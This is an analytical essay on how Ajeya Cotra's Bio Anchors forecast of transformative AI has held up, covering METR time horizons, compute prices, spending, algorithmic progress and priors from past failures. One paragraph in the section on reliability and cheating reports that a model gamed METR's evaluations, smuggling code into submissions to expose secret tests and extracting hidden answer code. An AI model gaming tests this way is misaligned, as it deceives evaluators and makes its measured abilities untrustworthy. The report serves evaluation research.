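Training a model would be very expensive if it had to work for 16 hours to get each learning signal. GPT-3 got a signal for every token, or about four per second at human speed. Spacing those signals 16 hours apart would have multiplied its training compute by 16 × 3,600 × 4, or about 230,000. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, including the computation used to adjust its parameters, so at the 2020 price Cotra used, 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training would have cost about $700 billion. Chips have since become cheaper, but even a tenth of that would be a huge amount for one training run, so developers have almost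 certainly found a cheaper way to train models for long tasks.

Part of the saving arises because METR measures a task by the hours a person needs, whereas Cotra counts the seconds the model works. Models often write a program in one go where a person would build it up bit by bit. If a model produces 10,000 words of reasoning and code for a job that takes a programmer all day, it does only about 40 minutes of work at human speed.

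Some of the improvement also looks like transfer from short tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A model can practise all of these on short problems, and small improvements make a big difference to long tasks. If a model gets 99 percent of its steps right and can't correct its mistakes, it completes about 90 percent of 10-step tasks but only 37 percent of 100-step tasks. If it gets 99.9 percent of its steps right, it completes about 90 percent of the 100-step tasks.

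This arithmetic weakens the evidence for Cotra's explanation. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, so systems would master short tasks first even if training for long ones took no extra compute. Her model predicts the order in which abilities appeared, but almost anyone would have predicted the same order.

Developers also seem to be paying for longer training tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, links the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if it succeeds. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of compute spending. While that fraction is small, a developer can multiply it several times without greatly increasing the total budget, but this can't go on for long. A slowdown would suggest that recent progress depended on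 buying more of this training, while continued growth at the same rate would mean that transfer or better methods were contributing more.

Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, and models are weaker there. This also suggests that skill at short tasks does not carry over freely to long ones, since otherwise the difficulty of checking answers would probably matter less. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely. Improvement in so many fields is easier to explain if at least some of it is general.

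Outsiders can't settle this, because the companies keep the details of their training secret. When METR examined AI research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The most plausible account is that word-by-word training, which takes little compute per example, supplies most of the knowledge, and a much smaller number of long attempts teach the model to use it. This matches the case Cotra describes in which long-horizon skills need few examples. If so, her medium and long horizons overstate the compute needed to automate software work. This conclusion is much weaker for work that nobody knows how to score.

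### Reliability, cheating and open-ended work

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for many uses. One contributor to the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* observes that it is very valuable to a programmer who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer. Commercial use without supervision needs between 95 and 99.9 percent. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. It does report them at 80 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at that level is about four hours.

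In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that even the 80 percent figures greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their staff gave to AI. At Google, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, he gets 16 minutes after raising the company's own figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives 80 percent horizons roughly 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

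Some of this gap is expected, because METR's times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If time horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would also delay the forecasts by only about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's trend will be far too early for real research. But this evidence covers only five months at one company, which revised its method during that time, whereas METR's data go back to 2019.

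Cheating also makes the measurements less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may penalise it on tasks it could have completed honestly.

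Models do worst on open-ended tasks. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already begun to look beyond software tasks with clear answers. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

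The failure to design useful tests fits Cotra's concern about slow feedback. A programmer can run tests and learn within seconds that a piece of code is broken, but a researcher may need months to find out that a question wasn't worth asking.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra blamed the poor results of meta-learning up to 2020 on some combination of models that were too small and horizons that were too short. Her video-game example suggests that horizons were the larger problem for GPT-3. The model in that example needs at least 3 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had almost 60 times as many. But each training example takes an hour, so training would require about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

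She told Filan that she would put far more weight on short horizons for everything else if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies. Each level of the game would take good players an hour and give no score until they solved it.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, comes fairly close to this test. It measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that Astra needed 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than people, on average. The 99.9 percent score relied on special software around the model that rival developers can't use. With the foundation's neutral software, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

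Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't learn anything new after training. But it doesn't quite meet Cotra's condition, which was about the compute needed for training, because a high score could reflect either transfer that took little compute or practice on similar puzzles that took a lot. The environments are also closed and predictable, so a player who repeats an action in the same situation gets the same result. An employee learning a job over several months has to cope with changing goals and colleagues who disagree, and that slower kind of learning was the main reason Cotra gave for long horizons.

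## From required compute to a date

At the price Cotra used for 2020, 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training a model with the compute in her medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion. The date of transformative AI therefore depends on how quickly cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets make such a training run affordable. Cotra later said she hadn't put much thought into these three trends, and her estimate of how quickly methods would improve turned out to be badly wrong.

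### The trends as Cotra saw them in 2020

Cotra expected the compute that a dollar buys to double about every 2.5 years. Progress between 2008 and 2018 had been a little slower, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer, and she didn't want to extend the slower decade's trend over the rest of the century. She foresaw a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for neural networks, with a factor of three from moving data more efficiently and a factor of two from using less precise numbers. Later gains would have to come from unforeseen improvements or from new hardware, such as chips that compute with light. She allowed for a total improvement in compute per dollar of six orders of magnitude, which takes about 50 years, and said the forecast felt solid only until about 2040.

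She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion by 2025. She thought spending growth would then slow to a doubling every two years. According to Epoch AI, she capped spending at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total reduction. She allowed the least reduction for the anchors that already required little compute, because there would be less waste left to remove.

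### A worked example

For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. Five years of cheaper chips raise 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 4 × 10^17, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Better methods halve the requirement every two years. By 2040 they have cut it about a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is as far as Cotra's limit lets it fall. A developer then needs

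(3 × 10^31) ÷ (4 × 10^26) = 75,000

times as much compute as $1 billion bought in 2025. Each year, prices improve by a factor of 1.32 and budgets grow by a factor of 1.41, which together multiply affordable compute by 1.87. At that rate, a 75,000-fold increase takes 18 years, until 2043. The training run would cost about $500 billion by then. One percent of the US economy would be only about $400 billion, if it grew by 3 percent a year from $21 trillion in 2020, so the cap on spending pushes the date back to 2044.

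The same arithmetic gives a date for every anchor. The lifetime anchor appears at its adjusted median, 10^28 FLOP.

| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
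| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | after 2100 |

Under Cotra's trends, the short-horizon anchor alone implies an affordable training run in the mid-2030s, and the long-horizon anchor alone implies one in the 2060s. Her spreadsheet combines all the anchors and treats each as a wide range of possible values. Its overall median is 2052, somewhat later than the medium-horizon date above, probably in part because it assumes that spending growth slows gradually as budgets approach the cap.

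### What the full model gave

Summaries of Bio Anchors quote different probabilities, partly because some give the model's output and others give Cotra's own opinion.

| Forecast | Early chance | Even chance | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | 8% by 2030, 17% by 2036 | 2052 | 78% |
| Cotra's own view, 2020 | 15% by 2036 | 2050 | not given |
| Karnofsky's summary, 2021 | over 10% by 2036 | about 2055 | about 80% |
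| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 | 2040 | not given |

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander reports the model's figures as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Karnofsky rounded more heavily and said his own best guesses were similar to the report's. The year 2036 appears so often because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and Cotra wanted to check that claim. When she posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media.

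The model's percentages are for the year when training becomes affordable, so somebody would still have to decide to spend the money, prepare the training and wait for it to finish. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near future because there might be unforeseen obstacles, such as regulation. Her own estimate for 2036 was 15 percent, compared with the model's 17. She thought the model understated the chance in the more distant future, because researchers would by then have found approaches that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

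She also did not try to model outside events that could halt AI research. A commenter on her 2022 update objected that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that assumed no delay would all look bad in hindsight, because they had left out one of the most important factors.

### Spending and chips since 2020

Cotra's spending forecast can be compared with a later one by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some of the questions matched inputs to Bio Anchors, so Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

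The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Cotra's inputs gave a 46 percent chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050, while the superforecasters' inputs gave 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. The largest part of the difference came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to grow far more slowly, but chip prices also contributed.

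The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost immediately. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, which was already more than their median forecast for the largest training run by the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast, made two years earlier than theirs and for a later date, was closer. She was too high at first, expecting a $20 million run in 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. But her figure included unpublished models, which she guessed might be two to eight times larger than the largest published one.

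The superforecasters expected transformative AI even later than the model predicted with their inputs. Their median probability that economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2100 was 2.75 percent, compared with 19 percent for the experts. Their estimates for chips and spending therefore don't explain all of their scepticism.

Cotra overestimated the starting price of compute by about a factor of ten. She had used the rental price of an ageing chip, and large companies paid less than the advertised rate. In 2022 she raised her 2020 figure from 10^17 to nearly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI later estimated that the best-value chip delivered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at full speed, which real training runs don't sustain. Cotra's estimate of the rate of improvement was more accurate. She expected the compute a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI found that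 for the best chips it doubled about every three.

Affordable compute is price performance multiplied by spending, so the most useful check is on the total. Cotra's original inputs put the largest run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI counted a few models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and projected more than 200 by 2030. Her total was about right even though her starting price was too pessimistic, which suggests that she overestimated how much developers would spend on a single run.

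Cotra's expectation that the boom would slow after 2025 is more doubtful. According to Epoch AI figures quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.6 per year. Starting from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, that gives about 2.4 × 10^29 in 2030, while Cotra's slower trends give only 9 × 10^27. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by then the power available to a network of US data centres would support a run of between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and the supply of chips would support about 9 × 10^29. Growth at the current rate is therefore physically possible until 2030, if companies are willing to pay for it.

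### How fast do methods improve?

Cotra said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, less than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained well-known image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

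They also cited similar progress in software for certain scheduling and planning problems. A 2013 study by Katja Grace covered six fields, and Paul Christiano summarised its results for Cotra as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute needed halves every | Reduction over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields, slowest (Grace) | 36 months | 10-fold |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 24 months | 32-fold |
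| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 180-fold |
| Planning software, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 600-fold |
| Image classifiers, re-estimated in 2022 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 9 months | 10,000-fold |
| Frontier models (Epoch AI, quoted by Alexander) | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |

Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than most of her evidence suggested, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a narrow test such as image classification, but they cannot do this for a transformative model because nobody has trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total compute requirement fell by half. She added that some readers would reasonably assume a faster decline.

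Alexander thinks the opposite adjustment was right. He cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings. Work at the frontier is harder and has more room for improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo made the related point, in his review of Hadshar's comparison, that measuring savings on existing tests misses the value of methods that produce new abilities.

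These measurements don't all describe the same quantity, so the fastest rate isn't necessarily the most accurate. Savings in image classification may not carry over to language, and savings in either may not carry over to running a scientific project. Cotra's concern about narrow tests still applies to the Epoch AI figure, since no one has yet trained a transformative model. But the gap between the rates is too large to ignore. Over ten years, her rate for the medium-horizon anchor reduces the requirement 32-fold, while the Epoch AI rate reduces it by a factor nearly 2,000 times larger.

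A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had already reported hearing from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, that efficiency was doubling every year. Early in 2023, after comparing Cotra's inputs with the tournament's, Hadshar shortened Cotra's halving times for algorithmic progress by about a third and made spending grow more slowly. With both changes, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, only slightly higher than before.

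### Cotra's revisions

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), mostly because she lowered her requirement for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough. If the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI systems that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

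She thought automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She also thought AI research suited short training horizons, since programmers record their work in detail in code and can test small changes quickly. By 2022 she no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She hadn't seen much evidence, though, that training this ability now took less compute. She also gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough. Language models get a training signal about once per second at human speed, while her short-horizon anchor had assumed one every 32 seconds on average.

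She also corrected the starting price of compute, and she expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and research, which would make both improve faster. Partly automated AI research could speed them up further. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale for two more years, and on some benchmarks models had advanced faster than forecasters predicted. The Chinchilla result, however, supported a later date because it raised the data requirement in her formula.

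She openly acknowledged the pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her mind too slowly. But most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

Readers criticised the shape of the new forecast. It gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050, so the chance per year dropped from nearly 4 percent before 2040 to 1 percent afterwards. Cotra replied that the spending boom couldn't last, because by the 2040s or 2050s developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars per model and would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but answered that her numbers made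 sense only if she was fairly sure it would slow around 2040, since uncertainty about the timing would make the curve smoother.

In a later exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she put the chance of reaching a milestone well short of transformative AI at 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI was about 5 percent by 2028 and about 10 percent by 2031 or 2032. Part of this roughly fivefold increase reflects the easier milestone.

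### Were the trends wrong, or the requirement?

By 2026, Alexander thought most serious forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and in August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast slightly earlier. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he asks why Cotra's median was so much later, and relies on a 2025 review by John Crox of Tom Davidson's version of the model. According to Crox, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. They expected methods to improve about 30 percent a year, but the measured figure was 200 percent. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

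The figures Alexander quotes support his emphasis on algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth, with physical compute accounting for the rest. However, Cotra's own trends slow to about 2.6-fold per year after 2025 because she expected the spending boom to fade. If the boom continues, physical compute will account for nearly half of the wider gap after 2025.

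The rows below show how each correction alone changes the worked example. All of them use the medium-horizon anchor and 4 × 10^26 FLOP of physical compute in 2025.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Affordable in |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Methods improve 3-fold per year, up to her 1,000-fold limit | 2044 |
| Methods improve 3-fold per year, without a limit | 2032 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6-fold per year after 2025 | 2035 |
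| Both growth rates, without a limit on methods | 2030 |
| Requirement lowered to suit a model with 10^12 parameters | 2031 |

Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference in the second row because Cotra's own rate already reaches the thousandfold limit by 2040, before anyone can afford the training run. Alexander's explanation therefore depends on both raising the rate and removing the limit. There is some reason to remove it, since a threefold improvement every year from 2020 would have passed a thousandfold during 2026. But nobody knows where the real limit is, and a forecast of 2030 assumes a total improvement of more than 80,000 times.

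The last row keeps Cotra's trends but changes the compute requirement. She assumed 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 300 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has. In her formula, a model 300 times smaller needs roughly 29,000 times less training compute. If a model of that size could be transformative, the date would be 2031 even with slow algorithmic progress. Long before Alexander's essay, Kokotajlo got a similar result, a median of about 2030, by replacing only Cotra's estimate of the required compute with one he found reasonable.

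Either correction alone is enough to produce an early date. Applying both in full would count some of the same progress twice, because better methods are part of the reason small models can now do so much. We can't cleanly tell from the record of AI models whether her original requirement was too high or fell faster than she predicted. Her forecasts of spending and prices are easier to judge, because both can be measured without deciding what a transformative model would need.

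A reply to Alexander's essay makes the separation look even harder. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander highlights a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's penalty for engineers' designs being worse than nature's, which her report put at about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph notes that most of the comparisons behind the penalty, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Cotra nevertheless treated the result as the requirement for 2020 methods and subtracted later improvements from it. If she had done the same calculation in 2000, halving the requirement every two years would have made it a thousand times lower by 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

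Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide range of possible values but used single values for the rates at which prices and methods improve. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed. Alexander adds that formally testing the model with ranges for these rates might have shown how much the forecast depended on them. The published model gave transformative AI a less than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030.

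He still regards the episode as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looked impressive six years later. A critic of such arguments objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs to match dates they already believe. Kokotajlo, who had adjusted Cotra's spreadsheet and got about 2030, admitted that intuition is central to his models, but he thought that working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions in this case.

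Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon length hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress, but this depends on the growth rate. With Cotra's trends, the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 28 years apart, at 2035 and 2063. With the measured rates and no limits on growth, they become affordable in 2027 and 2034, seven years apart. But the 2034 date requires a training run of about 3 × 10^31 physical FLOP, 15 times the largest run that Epoch AI thinks the US power supply could support in 2030. If growth slows before 2034, horizon length will again make a difference of many years.

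## What the absence of transformative AI so far shows

Cotra gave each anchor a wide range of compute requirements, and the low ends of some ranges were amounts that companies had already used to train models. The lifetime anchor, for example, implied a substantial chance that a transformative model needed less compute than AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019. No transformative model existed in 2020, so she had to decide how much to lower the probability of these low requirements.

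### The cheap run that nobody made

AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have afforded a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion. A transformative model would be worth far more than that. Cotra reasoned that if such a run would have produced one, some company should already have trained it and profited, or should at least have trained models with a massive economic effect. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the hypothesis that prices already reflect the information available to investors. If transformative AI had been achievable at that cost, investors were pricing AI companies far too low.

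She also thought that technology usually improves gradually. For the lifetime anchor to be right, the yearly value added by AI would have had to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, with no period of moderately faster growth in between. She expected AI to be earning much more by 2020 if the lifetime anchor was right, even though she didn't believe that markets are always efficient or that progress is always smooth.

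To turn this into numbers, she multiplied the probability of each possible requirement R by a weight w(R). The weight represents how likely it is that nobody would have built transformative AI by 2020 if R were the true requirement. She set it to zero below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for AlphaStar, and to one above 10^27 FLOP. Between those values,

w(R) = (log₁₀ R − 23) ÷ 4.

A requirement of 10^24 FLOP therefore keeps a quarter of its probability, 10^25 keeps half and 10^26 keeps three-quarters. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the requirements that keep only part of their probability would cost between $1 million and $10 billion. She then scaled each distribution back up so that it added to 100 percent.

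The update removed about 30 percent of the probability in the lifetime anchor, about 10 percent in the short-horizon anchor, and less than 5 percent in each of the others. Cotra also counted these losses against the anchors when she chose their weights, since anchors that gave success by 2020 a higher probability had turned out less accurate. There she described the update against the lifetime anchor as "almost a factor of ~2", but removing 30 percent is a factor of only 1.4. The difference has little effect on the forecast, because she set the anchor's final weight of 5 percent by judgement and had other reasons for keeping it low.

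She applied the same reasoning to models meant to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Researchers had failed to build one, which counts against the genome anchor because that anchor implies that a training run about the size of GPT-3's would have been enough.

Cotra had another argument against the genome anchor. Networks with so few parameters would be much cheaper to train, so if they were easy to design, researchers would already have been using them for language, games and images. This seems the safer use of market reasoning, because any laboratory could have tested the idea on a small model and saved money immediately.

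Models have since learned unfamiliar puzzle games, but only after the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP. This fits her estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for an ordinary network, but supports it only weakly, because training methods also improved greatly over the same years.

### The same update with the runs of 2025

Five more years without transformative AI should remove more probability. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate. It uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the size of the largest training run by 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's count of a few models above 10^26 FLOP.

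The anchors estimate how much compute training would take with 2020 methods, so the 2025 run must first be converted into 2020 terms. If methods improve threefold per year, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as 243 FLOP did in 2020, and the run is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. If the compute required halves only every three years, as Cotra assumed for the short-horizon anchor, the factor is 3.2 and the run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

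The next step applies her rule again, giving no weight below the size of the largest run and full weight at 10,000 times that size. For simplicity, bell curves on a logarithmic scale replace her distributions. A standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor and 4.5 for the short-horizon anchor roughly reproduces the 30 and 10 percent she removed. The medium and long horizons also use 4.5. All the losses are measured from her distributions before the 2020 update.

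| Anchor | Median FLOP before any update | Removed in 2020 | Removed by 2025, slow algorithmic progress | Removed by 2025, fast algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 30% | 72% | 86% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 10% | 35% | 51% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | under 5% | 13% | 23% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | under 5% | 3% | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is fast, the weight on the lifetime anchor falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and the weight on the short-horizon anchor falls from 20 percent to about 14 percent. The combined weight on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that all the anchors are too low rises from 35 percent to about 44 percent. Taken by itself, the absence of transformative AI so far raises the estimate of the compute required, while most forecasters were moving their dates earlier. Fast algorithmic progress makes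 each year without transformative AI count against more of the low requirements, but it also brings the remaining requirements within reach sooner.

But the rule doesn't transfer well to 2025. In 2020 its sliding part ended at a run costing $10 billion, which a very rich company could barely have afforded. In 2025 it would end at 10,000 times the largest run, which would cost more than a trillion dollars even on the best-value chips running at full speed. Nobody could have made that run, so its absence provides no evidence. If the sliding part ends at 100 times the largest run instead, the cost there is roughly $12 billion, close to the 2020 figure. The loss with fast progress then falls from 51 to 42 percent for the short horizon and from 23 to 17 percent for the medium horizon.

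### Would a company have known?

Cotra's argument depends on companies recognising a worthwhile training run before they pay for it. AlphaStar learned only to play StarCraft, so its lack of economic effect is weak evidence of what a general model trained with the same compute could have done. Her confidence about requirements below 10^23 FLOP therefore also comes mostly from the market argument, since nobody had seriously tried and failed to train a transformative model on that scale.

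A company may also have the money but lack the data, training environments or model design it needs. She assumes in her estimates that suitable data and environments exist and that researchers have two to five years to design the model. If the true requirement in 2020 was 10^25 FLOP, a company could have started work that year and still not have built transformative AI by 2023. Giving the lowest requirements no weight is therefore too strict on this definition, although the sliding weight above 10^23 FLOP partly allows for this.

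The market also probably lacked a clear view of what large training runs were worth. Even the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated how much companies would spend on them, though people inside the companies may have known better. But the argument requires only that one well-funded company would have seen the opportunity, so it still has some force against very low estimates of the compute required.

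Cotra expected that if a transformative model were within easy reach, AI would already be earning a great deal, and in 2020 it wasn't. AI companies now earn large revenues from general-purpose models. AI is still far from making the world economy grow ten times faster, but these revenues are the kind of intermediate stage she expected to come first. Commercial revenue, which counted against a nearby threshold in 2020, is therefore now mild evidence for one.

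The most defensible update for 2025 keeps the cutoff but shrinks the sliding part above it. Companies have trained general models with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using the best methods they had, and have sold them to anyone who would pay. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, the effects should be visible by now or very soon. The case that a run ten times larger would also have fallen short is much weaker.

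### Counting failures since 1956

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson (2021) tried to measure how much evidence past failures to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) provide, without first estimating how much compute AGI requires. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much work and compute went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

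He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was initially equally likely. For AI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

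Davidson rejected this result because the rule implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent.

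He therefore used a more general rule, in which the chance of success on the next trial is

1 ÷ (N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and n is again the number of failures. Failures lower the estimate faster when v, which Davidson called "virtual successes", is smaller. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson mostly kept v at 1, which conveniently makes the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials 50%.

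To choose N, he looked at how long comparable achievements had taken. He listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and found that they took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and correcting for this suggested a first-year chance of about 1/300. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a chance below 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

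The table shows how much 64 years of failure change the forecast for different starting points. The middle column gives the chance of success in the first 16 years, for comparison with the chance in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036.

| Chance of success in the first year | First 16 years, before any failures | By 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
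| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI so far counts heavily against forecasts of quick success, but hardly at all against forecasts that it would take centuries. Davidson concluded that this record can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent. Someone who puts it at 1 percent must have started with a very low estimate in 1956, and should be able to defend that estimate without pointing to the failures since.

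### Why failures at low compute weigh little

That table gives equal weight to 1960 and 2020, though researchers in 2020 had far more help and far faster machines. Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the AI research done so far. AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent for American research as a whole, so the coming years contained more trials than usual. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

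If a trial is instead defined as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system, his central estimate rises to 15 percent. Time alone adds no trials under this definition. If researchers worked for thirty years on machines of about 1 MIPS, as Moravec said they did, those years added almost no trials.

In one version of the compute calculation, Davidson supposed that developers must run a brain-sized program for at least two weeks to find its faults, which takes about 10^21 FLOP, and that no smaller run could produce AGI. He also supposed an even chance of success by the time a run uses 10^41 FLOP, the compute used by evolution. These figures are 20 orders of magnitude apart, and each order of magnitude can count as one trial, since the size of the unit makes little difference.

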